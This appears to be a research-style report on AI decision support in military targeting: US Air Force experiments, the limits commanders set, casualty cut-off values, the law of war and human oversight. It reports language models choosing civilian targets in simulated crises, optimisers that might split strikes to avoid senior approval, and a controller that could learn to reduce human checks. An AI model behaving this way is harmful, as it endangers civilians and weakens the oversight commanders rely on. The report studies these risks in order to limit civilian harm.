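But the best tool had a lot of human help. Its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. Few headquarters could count on that much preparation when reports arrive late and contradict one another.

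The documents gave the probability that a given missile or jammer would defeat a given target, so an important part of the weaponeering was already done. The tools had to combine these probabilities with fuel, timing and routes, which is much closer to allocation. The high score is compatible with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's doubts about weaponeering, because the experiment hardly tested it.

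The experiment also didn't properly test the weather problem that Claude had described after the second experiment. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could score 97 per cent in this experiment and still recommend an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said his team saw no *hallucinations*, meaning false or irrelevant output, but an option that fails to account for cloud may not contain a false statement.

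The Air Force, which wants to develop this technology, also judged the results. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how the judges scored a course of action, or whether they knew which ones came from software. Henley gives no separate score for expected civilian harm, although an option can be viable and tactically valid and still endanger more people than another that would work just as well.

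First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force tried to connect several of these steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that one company's program identified what was happening, another's matched capabilities to it, and a third's generated courses of action. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now complete five or six in that time.

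Sochia's estimate is encouraging, but it comes from one participant, and his team had gained a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was unfinished and that early trends pointed to faster decisions and more options. He didn't say what share of those options were viable.

That share matters especially when programs depend on one another. If each of three programs is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A later program might catch an earlier mistake but is more likely to build on it.

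A later DASH experiment in 2026 used the orchestrator again and added mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement. This addition was valuable because a permitted option can become forbidden within hours. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the experiment supported the idea that a well-designed tool can free up people's attention, but again gives no viability figures for people or machines. The 2025 figures therefore remain the best available, and no second test has publicly confirmed the 97 per cent figure.

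### Language models and civilian targets

The DASH results show little about how a tool treats civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured this directly for three general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, in which the models acted for the countries involved over a series of turns. He counted how often they chose civilian and dual-use targets, and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they would tolerate.

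All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation on average, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average simulated casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the simulations, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Matching a weapon to a target that analysts and lawyers have already checked is a much narrower task. If software limited the model to an approved target list, the model could not choose a school unless the list was wrong, but it could still recommend the more harmful of two options for the depot. The casualty values are therefore more relevant to weapon matching than the breach rates.

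The increase over time is harder to interpret. It might mean that models become more tolerant of harm when responding to a long record of earlier violence, which would be worrying in a headquarters that used the same model throughout a campaign. But a simulated crisis can also escalate, and human players might choose harsher actions in later turns too. Running the same scenarios with officers would help separate these explanations.

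Drinkall tested the public versions of the models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Companies have since released newer models. His results are therefore weak evidence about any system now in service, but they show that the choice of model can matter a great deal. In the same simulations, one model chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as another. The Air Force's orchestrator makes it easier to replace one company's software with another's, so every replacement would need a test like Drinkall's.

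## How do limits set by the commander remove options?

Weapon matching gives the staff a list of options, and the commander's limits shorten it. Some limits forbid an option. Others leave it open but require a more senior person to decide, and others set which permitted options the staff should prefer. A database may store all three the same way, as a number or a "yes" in a field, but a program that confuses them will give the commander the wrong list.

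### Forbidding, referring and ranking

The no-strike list is the plainest prohibition, because it removes every option against a listed place at once. It covers hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from a target list because nothing on it is a target.

A *restricted target* is a valid target against which the force may not take certain actions. The restriction might rule out cluster munitions or require the staff to coordinate with a particular agency first. It might also protect phone towers that the enemy uses but the attacker also needs. A restriction removes only some options, and the headquarters that set it can lift it, so a program has to store who imposed each restriction as well as what it forbids.

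BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes the US military's casualty cut-off value (NCV) as the number of civilian casualties an operation may cause before its commander has to ask senior leaders. An option above that number is still open, but senior leaders decide whether to use it.

*Sensitive-target review* is the procedure that sends some strikes to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval. The grounds for review include a high risk of collateral damage, diplomatic trouble, environmental harm such as contaminated water, and hostile public opinion. An option that endangers nobody may therefore still need their approval if the depot is close to a neighbouring country. Urgent strikes are not exempt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a ballistic missile site that needs immediate action but exceeds the collateral damage criteria, so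 the commander has to seek approval while time is running out.

Regional commanders normally set the criteria for this review in their plans, orders or rules of engagement. A list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marks the instruction containing the detailed procedure as secret, so outsiders can't check the procedure.

A commander might tell the staff to prefer the option with the lowest expected harm, or the one that is ready soonest. Ranking rules like these don't remove any options in principle, but busy staff may never read the low-ranked ones.

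| What the limit does | Examples | What software should report |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an option | No-strike list, restrictions on a target, many rules of engagement | Not permitted, and who imposed the ban |
| Sends the decision upward | Casualty cut-off value, sensitive-target review | Needs a decision from a named authority |
| Ranks the options | Preference for lower harm or faster action | The option's position and the reason for it |

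Intelligence agencies may comment on a target that the force could easily have misunderstood, but under US doctrine their comments don't limit the commander's authority to strike it. A program would overstate an agency's doubts if it treated them as a ban, though it would be worse to leave them out because they aren't binding.

### When software treats a trigger as permission

Suppose the cut-off value for the depot is 2 expected civilian deaths. A program might show every option at or below 2 in green, with the word "approved". But the cut-off only determines whether the commander has to ask anyone else, not whether the deaths are acceptable. If the army moved its trucks out last night, even one death would be very hard to justify, and the program would still show the option in green.

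The program might also delete every option above 2 expected deaths. Options that should go to a senior commander would then be ruled out without any commander having decided against them. For example, if rocket launchers in the depot's yard are about to fire on a town, a senior commander might lawfully accept an option with 4 expected deaths, but can't consider it if the software has already removed it.

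A cut-off also applies to each strike separately. One strike with 6 expected deaths needs approval, while three strikes with 2 each don't, although the expected toll is the same. A planner who split a strike to avoid seeking approval would know they were doing so, but an optimiser could split it without anyone intending that, because referral takes time and its rules reward speed. The software should therefore also compare the total expected deaths from related strikes with the cut-off.

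Even when used correctly, the number does not by itself determine who should approve a strike. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the decision to authorise a strike or refer it to a higher authority will not rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process". An officer may have good reason to refer an option with an estimate of 1, such as when the estimate relies on old images. The software needs to make referring an option as easy as approving it.

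### Where the casualty cut-off value came from

Different accounts date the US cut-off value (NCV) to 2001, 2003 or 2011. The history in Defense Daily largely explains the difference. The idea of a numerical limit arose after a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001, the US military used a limit of 30 in Iraq in 2003, and the term NCV was in use by 2011. The 2011 date is therefore roughly when the term appeared, about ten years after the practice began.

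Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, led the Air Force cell for Predator drone operations on the night of the attempt on Omar. He told Defense Daily that a drone found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four other people. Gersten's team believed the four were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said that nobody could prove they were and that the commander could not shoot, and Omar drove away.

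Gersten says that US Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance. He says the numbers were meant to stop lawyers and other "second guessers" from questioning a commander. If the limit was six and there were four people around the target, the commander could go ahead. On this account, people made the mistake of treating the number as permission from the beginning, long before that mistake could be built into software. This is one participant's recollection after twenty years, and he dislikes NCVs, so others at the conference may have had different aims.

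The values varied widely. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Most targets also had a value of zero during much of the Obama administration. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that the force could hit a target with a value of zero, such as a machine-gun position, with no chance of killing civilians. According to BuzzFeed News, the official report on a strike that killed civilians near Hatra, Iraq, gave the standard as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it.

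Sources also disagree on when the rules loosened. Military Times reported new, looser rules in April 2016, while Defense Daily puts the change at the end of that year. Both may be right if the standard value stayed at zero for most targets while commanders found it easier to get exceptions. That would fit the account of Gersten, who was a deputy commander in the war against ISIS in 2015 and 2016. He says he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request an NCV of 15, and that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

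The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018, a decision that attracted little public attention. A spokesman said it had removed them from doctrine because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful", and listed their removal among the lessons of the war against ISIS.

Joint doctrine from September 2018 still requires sensitive-target review if collateral damage concerns are likely to exceed the regional command's criteria. Those criteria may well contain numbers, but the public can't check. The casualty worksheet also remained part of the estimation method, so commanders can still receive a casualty estimate, but without a standard number to compare it with. Numerical limits haven't disappeared from war, since journalists have reported them in Gaza.

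### Was it right to remove it?

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that an NCV or something similar forces people to discuss, before they enter a conflict, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that people who order airstrikes need a check that makes them consider civilians because, unlike soldiers on the ground, they usually don't meet the people they endanger.

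Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. This is plausible, because leaders show everyone what they want by setting a low value. But commanders may also set low values when the fighting is easier. A force that raises the value as it enters a crowded city will probably kill more civilians there, and some of the increase would have happened even if the value had stayed the same. A fair test would compare similar strikes under different values, and Woods cited no such comparison.

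David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued that an NCV of zero demands far more than international law does. He thinks it prolongs a war and gives a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities, and that a rule against any civilian deaths would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. These are serious harms, and an estimate that counts only deaths from the strike will leave them out. But his arguments have much less force against an NCV of 5. Even an NCV of zero wasn't a ban, because a commander could ask to exceed it.

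Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, argued that an NCV serves little purpose if the estimate of deaths is unreliable. He said the military never compared expected deaths with actual ones, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. His own team had used old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

An airstrike in Mosul in March 2017, when NCVs were still in use, shows what Garlasco means. US forces dropped one bomb on a building to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike didn't know that civilians were inside. No cut-off value could have helped him, because he had no large estimate to compare with it. Removing the cut-off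 wouldn't have helped either, because he would still have judged proportionality without knowing about the civilians. Garlasco's criticism therefore supports checking estimates more than it supports removing NCVs.

Gersten got approval every time he called, which is a stronger objection to referral. If the senior commander always says yes, the call takes time and changes nothing. Having to call might still have deterred some weak requests, and Gersten may have called only when he had a strong case. He also says that a proper discussion could take hours when there was time for one, so referral may have worked better for planned strikes than for urgent ones.

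On balance, the case for a fixed trigger is stronger than the case for none, provided that nobody describes a number below it as acceptable. A trigger guarantees that a second person considers the worst options, even if the commander is in a hurry and might otherwise forget to ask for a review. The Pentagon's public reasons for removing it were too brief to show that anything else serves the same purpose.

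Garlasco sees *civilian harm mitigation* as a replacement for the NCV. It is a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them and learning from the results. The Intercept (2022) reported that the Pentagon's plan for this had 11 main objectives, and Garlasco called it the first department-wide standard for civilian harm. The programme is much broader than an NCV and could fix the estimates he criticised. But it doesn't fully replace the NCV, because it isn't a test that software or a staff officer can apply to an individual option.

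### Four options, three limits

In a hypothetical example, the target is an enemy command post in a village, and the staff has four options.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths (range) | Hours until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4 (1–12) | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 (0–6) | 2 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.3 (0–2) | 6 |
| D | 0.55 | 0 (0–0) | 1 |

In this example, the commander sets three firm limits: at least a 0.70 chance of success, no more than 2 expected deaths, and readiness within 4 hours. Because the limits are firm, the staff can't refer option A to a higher commander.

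Option A fails the limit on expected deaths, C the limit on time, and D the limit on chance of success. Only B meets every limit, so a program that shows the commander only option B has applied the limits correctly.

The 4-hour limit also hides option C, which would be ready two hours after the deadline. C is expected to cause less than a third as many deaths as B and is only slightly less likely to succeed. Whether to wait depends on the reason for the limit, but the program stores only the number. If the enemy staff will leave the village within 4 hours, C is useless. If someone chose 4 hours because the planning shift ends then, waiting is clearly worth considering.

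The US casualty worksheet would round C's casualty estimate up from 0.3 to 1, the same as B's, making C look worse than it is. The commander would then see two options with equal harm, one of them late and less likely to work.

The program rules out D because it tests one attempt at a time. Two independent attempts would both fail with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so the chance of at least one success would be about 0.80. Two attempts with D would therefore match B's chance of success, with no expected deaths.

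The two attempts may not be independent. If the first fails because the command post isn't where the staff thinks it is, the second will fail for the same reason. But the second attempt can be less likely to work than the first, which has a 0.55 chance. To reach 0.70 overall, it needs only a one-in-three chance of working after the first has failed (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.33 is about 0.70).

The staff could also try D first and use B only if D fails. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of success is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.91, slightly better than A's. The expected deaths are 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, less than half of B's. Both options are ready within the deadline, although the staff would have to find out quickly whether D had worked. The output of a program that discards D at the start will not include this plan.

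An option can also pass every limit without being the least harmful one available. Suppose the staff adds option E, with a 0.82 chance of success, 2 expected deaths and 3 hours until ready. E and B both pass. If the program ranks the remaining options by chance of success, E comes first because its chance is two percentage points higher, even though its expected deaths are twice B's. The law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm where feasible, but a limit of 2 expected deaths doesn't favour an option with 1 over an option with 2.

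### When the numbers are uncertain

B's estimate of 1 death is an average. It might reflect an 80 per cent chance of no deaths, a 10 per cent chance of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of 6 (0.4 + 0.6 = 1). B would then pass a limit of 2 expected deaths despite having a 20 per cent chance of killing more than 2 people.

The commander could apply the limit to the top of the range instead. B's range reaches 6, so this would remove B and leave no option that meets the deadline.

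A commander can also require confidence that nobody will die. In 2013 President Obama announced a standard of "near-certainty" that a lethal strike against a terrorist would not kill or injure any civilians. Dilanian (2014) reports in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* that the White House later said it was not applying that standard to the bombing in those two countries. A program would need a number for "near-certainty", which the phrase doesn't give. If the commander sets it at 95 per cent and C has an 85 per cent chance of causing no deaths, neither B nor C passes.

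| What the harm limit applies to | Survivors with a 4-hour deadline | Survivors with a 6-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, at most 2 | B | B and C |
| Top of the range, at most 2 | None | C |
| At least a 95 per cent chance of no deaths | None | None |

Options in the table must still have at least a 0.70 chance of success from a single attempt, so D never appears. An empty list is useful because it shows the commander that the limits conflict and that the remaining choices are to wait, accept more risk, try a combination such as D twice, or not strike.

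Using the top of the range is more cautious, but it makes the result depend on how each analyst sets the range. If an analyst admits to knowing little about a building and reports a wide range, the program removes the option. If a more confident analyst with the same evidence reports 0 to 2, the program keeps the option. Over time, staff may learn to report narrow ranges. A commander who wants to use ranges this way should require a common method for setting them and check them against actual outcomes.

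D's range of 0 to 0 is also worth checking, because the standard casualty estimate leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions. The zero may mean only that nobody counted the people at risk, though it may be right if, for example, D only interrupts the command post's communications.

### The order of the tests

If the limits are fixed and the staff applies each one to a single option at a time, the order of the limits doesn't change which options remain. An option must pass all three tests, and only B does. If the staff stops analysing an option once it fails, the order does affect how much work the staff does and what it learns.

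| When the staff tests for harm | Options that get a harm estimate |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C and D |
| Second, after the success test | A, B and C |
| Second, after the time test | A, B and D |
| Last | A and B |

Checking harm last halves the number of harm estimates, from four to two. If each takes an analyst 15 minutes, that saves half an hour, which matters when the deadline is 4 hours away. But C and D, the least harmful options, would have no estimate. The record would show that C was late and D was unlikely to work, but not that either would have endangered fewer people than B.

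The order of the tests can also change which options remain if one test compares options with each other. Suppose the program keeps the two options most likely to succeed and then applies the limit of 2 deaths. It keeps A and B, then removes A, which leaves only B. If it applies the death limit first, B, C and D remain, and it then keeps B and C as the two most likely to succeed. Any program that shows only its top few results contains a test like this, and its developers should apply the harm limit before it.

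A good display would keep rejected options visible without listing hundreds of them. One workable rule is to show any rejected option with less expected harm than the best option that meets every limit, along with the limit it failed and by how much. The commander would then see B, with notes that C is two hours late and D needs a second attempt. A would stay in the record but off the screen. Rough harm estimates would usually be enough to identify which options to show.

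The display should also show who can change each limit. The commander can extend a deadline, but if another headquarters set a restriction, only that headquarters may be able to lift it. If the no-strike list blocks an option because the law protects the place, a more senior officer cannot waive that protection.

### Varying the number of human checks

Commanders can also limit how much the software does without a person checking it. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a controller that sets this limit separately for each target. The proposal is meant for a large war with thousands of targets a day, when having people check every output would create a long queue.

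The controller takes two inputs. One is the image classifier's confidence that it has found a particular kind of target. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. The controller then chooses one of three levels of oversight:

- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every stage before the target moves on.
- **Moderate:** software carries out the stages, but a person inspects the classification or the assessment of unintended harm if it misses a strict threshold.
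- **Minimum:** software carries out every stage except the last.

At all three levels, a person makes the final decision to authorise the strike.

The controller uses *fuzzy logic*, a method in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Each of the four combinations activates a rule with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule gives a score for minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) oversight. If the four scores are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5, which means moderate oversight. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum oversight.

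The gradual categories avoid some of the problems of a hard limit, where 2.0 passes and 2.1 fails. But the final step still uses hard cutoffs, so an average of 0.24 gives minimum oversight and 0.26 gives moderate oversight.

A more serious problem is that neither input measures danger to civilians. A classifier might correctly identify the vehicles in the yard as rocket launchers, with 95 per cent confidence, but have no information about the apartments across the road. If the commander's risk tolerance is also high, the controller would choose minimum oversight, and nobody would examine the harm estimate until the final authorisation. Lowrance and colleagues mention the likelihood of collateral damage as a further input the controller could use, but it should be part of the basic version.

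The dial also combines the risk of wasting ammunition with the risk of harming civilians. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun may reasonably accept a greater chance of wasting a shell on an empty truck, but turning the dial to allow this also reduces the checks that protect civilians. Separate dials would let the commander accept one risk without the other. Alternatively, the controller could keep a minimum number of checks wherever civilians live nearby.

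Classifier confidence may also be unreliable. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes with scenes unlike their training pictures, but a classifier's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. If it stays high, the controller would reduce human checks on the detections that need them.

The outcome would then depend on the final check. If 1,000 targets arrive in an hour and ten officers share them, each officer has 36 seconds per target. The paper suggests giving more officers the authority to decide and letting busy headquarters pass targets to quieter ones. That would allow more time for each target, but an officer elsewhere may know less about the village.

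Lowrance and colleagues present a design and leave experiments to future work, so nobody knows yet whether it would save time or prevent mistakes. They also suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require, with rewards and penalties based on whether a person had to correct its past decisions. That version could wrongly learn that less oversight works better, because people correct only the mistakes they see, and fewer checks would lead to fewer corrections. To prevent this, people would have to check a random sample of the targets that had passed with minimum oversight and count the errors.

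## Where must a person judge, and what do law and policy require?

The War College controller leaves the final authorisation of every strike to a person. People who call for human control over AI in war usually mean this decision. But by then other people have made most of the judgements it rests on, some of them months before anyone noticed the depot.

| When | Judgement | Who makes it | What software may supply | What failure looks like |
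|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any target appears | Whether the data represent the places and people the force will meet | Developers and intelligence officers | Counts of what the data contain and lack | The training pictures include no civilian buses, so the classifier labels buses as army trucks |
| | Whether a model is good enough for a particular task | Testers, and the official who accepts the remaining risk | Test scores and the conditions of the test | A headquarters in a snowy town relies on a model that developers tested only in the desert |
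| | Which limits apply, and whether each one forbids, refers or ranks | The commander, higher headquarters and legal advisers | The effect each limit would have had on earlier plans | The program marks every option below a casualty cut-off value as "approved" |
| Phase two | Whether the target is a military objective | Analysts, the legal adviser and the commander | Detections, old reports and signs of change | The staff puts a bus garage on the target list |
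| Phase three | What effect the operation needs | Targeteers and weaponeers, from the commander's guidance | Estimates of damage and repair time | The staff plans to destroy a depot that it only needed to close for a weekend |
| | Whether an obstacle really rules an option out | Operations staff and the legal adviser | Stocks, crew qualifications and permissions | A blank entry in a database removes the least harmful option |
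| | Whether a harm estimate fits the option, and what it leaves out | The collateral damage analyst | The calculation, and alerts about new arrivals | A noon estimate stays attached to a midnight strike |
| Phase four | Whether another option would do the job with less harm | Planners, the legal adviser and the commander | A side-by-side comparison that includes rejected options | The safer option is fortieth on the list and nobody reads that far |
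| | Whether the expected harm would be excessive | The commander, with legal advice | Estimates, with their ranges and assumptions | The commander accepts a score as the answer |
| Execution | Whether the facts have changed enough to stop | The crew, and whoever directs the strike | Live detections | The crew dismisses an alert as another false alarm |
| Assessment | What happened, and which earlier judgement was wrong | Assessors and investigators | A comparison of estimates with results | The staff sees no bodies from the air and records no casualties |

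A judgement made before any target appears can affect thousands of strikes. Suppose an officer accepts a classifier knowing that 2 per cent of the vehicles it labels as military are civilian. If the force relies on 5,000 of those labels during a campaign, about 100 of the vehicles will be civilian. The commanders who approve individual strikes may catch some of these errors, but each commander sees only a few targets and may not know the error rate.

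Software can also merge several rows of the table into one. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and published with its own observations, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel warns that a system may turn many separate steps into a single output. The user must then judge only whether to rely on the system, and that judgement gets harder with every step the system takes over.

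### What Articles 51 and 57 require

*Additional Protocol I* is a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Two of its articles contain most of the rules that matter when a staff compares options.

Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and *indiscriminate* attacks, such as those not aimed at a specific military objective. It treats a disproportionate attack as one kind of indiscriminate attack. It also forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. To save ammunition, an optimiser might propose a single barrage covering both the depot and a military radio mast three streets away. That plan may be unlawful under this rule even though each target is lawful by itself.

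Article 57 sets out what an attacker has to do beforehand:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive;
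- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

The duty to minimise harm applies even when the harm would not be excessive. In practice it also comes first, because nobody can tell whether the remaining harm is excessive until the staff has settled on an option.

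Software can easily leave out the last two duties. Suppose the enemy division depends on both the depot and a bridge in open country, and losing either would delay its supplies by about the same amount. The staff should then choose the bridge, but a program that scores one target at a time will find the best option against the depot and never compare it with the bridge. Warnings get left out for a similar reason. Telephoning the bus company an hour before the strike might save everyone in its shed, but it might also give the army time to drive its trucks away. Someone has to weigh that, and nobody will if the list of options contains only weapons, aircraft and times.

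The first three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This clearly covers the commander and the planners, but it is much less clear that it covers an officer who set a classifier's threshold six months earlier, for no particular attack. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and this more general duty seems to fit such decisions better. But the treaty gives no test for when somebody preparing data has taken enough care.

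The law does not specify who must cancel an attack. An attack must stop if the problem "becomes apparent", so a pilot who sees people queuing outside the shed must act even though the commander has approved the strike. The law is less clear if a program detects the queue and puts an alert on a screen that nobody is watching, because one could argue that nothing has become apparent to anyone. But a force that installs an alert to protect civilians and then leaves it unattended can hardly rely on its own ignorance, and it would struggle to show that it had taken constant care.

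### The reasonable commander

Nobody knows exactly what a strike will do, so the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have expected. It usually compares them with a hypothetical *reasonable commander* who has normal training and experience, acts in good faith, and knows what the real commander knew or could have found out.

An early case concerned the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops destroyed homes and other buildings across northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him closely, but they didn't. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger, as it appeared to him at the time, could justify the destruction. More than fifty years later, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia put the test for proportionality in similar terms when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who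 had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

Commanders can therefore be wrong without breaking the law, but "reasonable use" means they can't simply avoid finding things out. AI decision support makes this standard harder to apply. Suppose the database contains a picture of a new tent behind the apartments, but the language model leaves the tent out of its summary, and the commander reads only the summary. Whether the picture was *reasonably* available depends on how long the commander had, whether the summary linked to its sources, and whether anyone had warned the commander that the model sometimes drops details. A reasonable commander with two days to plan would probably have somebody check the pictures,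 but if there were only a few seconds, the failure would seem to lie more with the people who designed the process.

According to the ICRC, a person who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all available sources. That seems right, although a second program that uses the same picture is not really a second source.

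Two reasonable commanders may also apply the standard to the same strike and reach different conclusions. A developer can't derive the legal test by training a program on strikes that commanders approved in the past, because the program would learn what those commanders accepted, including any strikes they should have refused.

### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either.

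These states are still bound by *customary law*, the rules that arise from what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation. The ICRC counts proportionality, the general duty of precaution and the duty to choose means and methods carefully among these rules. The United States doesn't accept everything in the Protocol as custom, but its *Law of War Manual* includes both proportionality and feasible precautions. A US commander who ignored a safer and equally practical option against the depot couldn't defend the choice by pointing out that the Senate never approved the treaty.

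The manual also affects how software defaults should be set. In a 2023 revision, the Pentagon told commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. A classifier that must label every vehicle either "military" or "civilian", with the threshold at 50 per cent, doesn't follow from that presumption. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to overcome it, and that is a legal judgement even if it is entered into the program as a number.

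### Does the judgement have to be human?

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, such as whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. They may consider the output of software, including weapons-effects models and collateral damage programs, but they can't transfer responsibility to it. US doctrine is compatible with this position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that strike decisions will not rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process", so numbers may inform a decision but can't be its only basis.

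This is the ICRC's interpretation of the treaty, and although the ICRC is authoritative, it doesn't make the law. The states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s did not write that only a human may judge proportionality, probably because none of their negotiators imagined that anything else could. Someone who cares mainly about results could object that a program that misjudged proportionality less often than tired officers would save lives, and that the law should therefore favor using it.

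That objection is strong for estimates. If a program counts the people in apartment blocks more accurately than analysts do, investigators can in principle prove it. The objection is much weaker for judging whether harm is "excessive", because no independent record of correct answers exists to measure a program's errors against, and the military advantage being weighed depends on the commander's own purpose. The ICRC's distinction between determinations and the information behind them therefore makes practical as well as legal sense.

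The line between analysis and legal judgement is not always easy to find, though. Whether the depot is a military objective is a legal determination, but if the program reports "12 army trucks, 95 per cent confidence", little seems left to determine. For this reason the ICRC attaches conditions to the use of such systems. Users should be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source and disregard it, and they need enough time to think. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, but speed is one of the main reasons militaries buy these systems. The ICRC doesn't propose a minimum time, and any single figure would be arbitrary. But a staff can calculate how long its officers have for each target, and ten seconds is plainly too short to meet the conditions. Experiments can test whether people scrutinise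 the output when they do have time.

### Can using the software become a duty?

If attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets and protect civilians, they might eventually have to use good software. According to the ICRC, some people argue that decision support allows the faster and fuller analysis of available information that the law calls for, while others reply that overreliance on opaque and biased systems would endanger civilians and make compliance harder.

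The alert imagined earlier, which detects civilians arriving near a target, gave 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones over 1,000 strikes. If each alert takes a minute to check, checking them all would take crews 140 minutes and reveal 45 groups of people they would otherwise have missed. A commander who already had this program, knew those figures and switched it off to save time would struggle to argue that using it was infeasible.

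There are also good arguments against a duty to use the software. The figures might come from a quiet town in summer and be of little use in a bombed one in winter. The enemy might learn to deceive the program. A duty to use it could also become a duty to obey it, because an officer who wrongly overruled it would have more to explain than one who wrongly followed it. And if the program's main effect is to let the staff strike sooner, waiting might be the better precaution.

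Lawyers debated a similar question about guided bombs. A common conclusion was that the law doesn't oblige states to buy them or to use them in every attack, but that a commander who has one available may have to use it where it would spare civilians without much military disadvantage. The same reasoning suggests a narrow duty to use AI tools. It would cover tools that a force already has, that independent tests have shown to work in similar conditions, and that supply information a person can check. A program that recommends which option to choose meets the last condition much less well, because checking a recommendation properly means repeating most of the comparison. Even where a commander had a duty to use a tool, the commander would not have to accept its output.

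### Does US policy on autonomous weapons cover decision support?

The main US policy on human judgement in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", including armed platforms with a crew on board. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

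The directive probably doesn't cover a program that ranks options on a headquarters computer, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that draws an operator's attention to potential targets or puts selected targets in order of priority. The same ranking software could therefore be covered if it were built into a missile launcher but exempt if it ran at a headquarters. Maven Smart System is a difficult case because it supports planning but can also send fire orders to artillery once somebody approves them.

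One proposal is to widen the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring the early judgements in the table under formal testing. But a weaponeering program may select no targets and still determine how many people a strike endangers, so a definition based on target selection could miss it. A better criterion would be whether an error in the output could change who gets hurt. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

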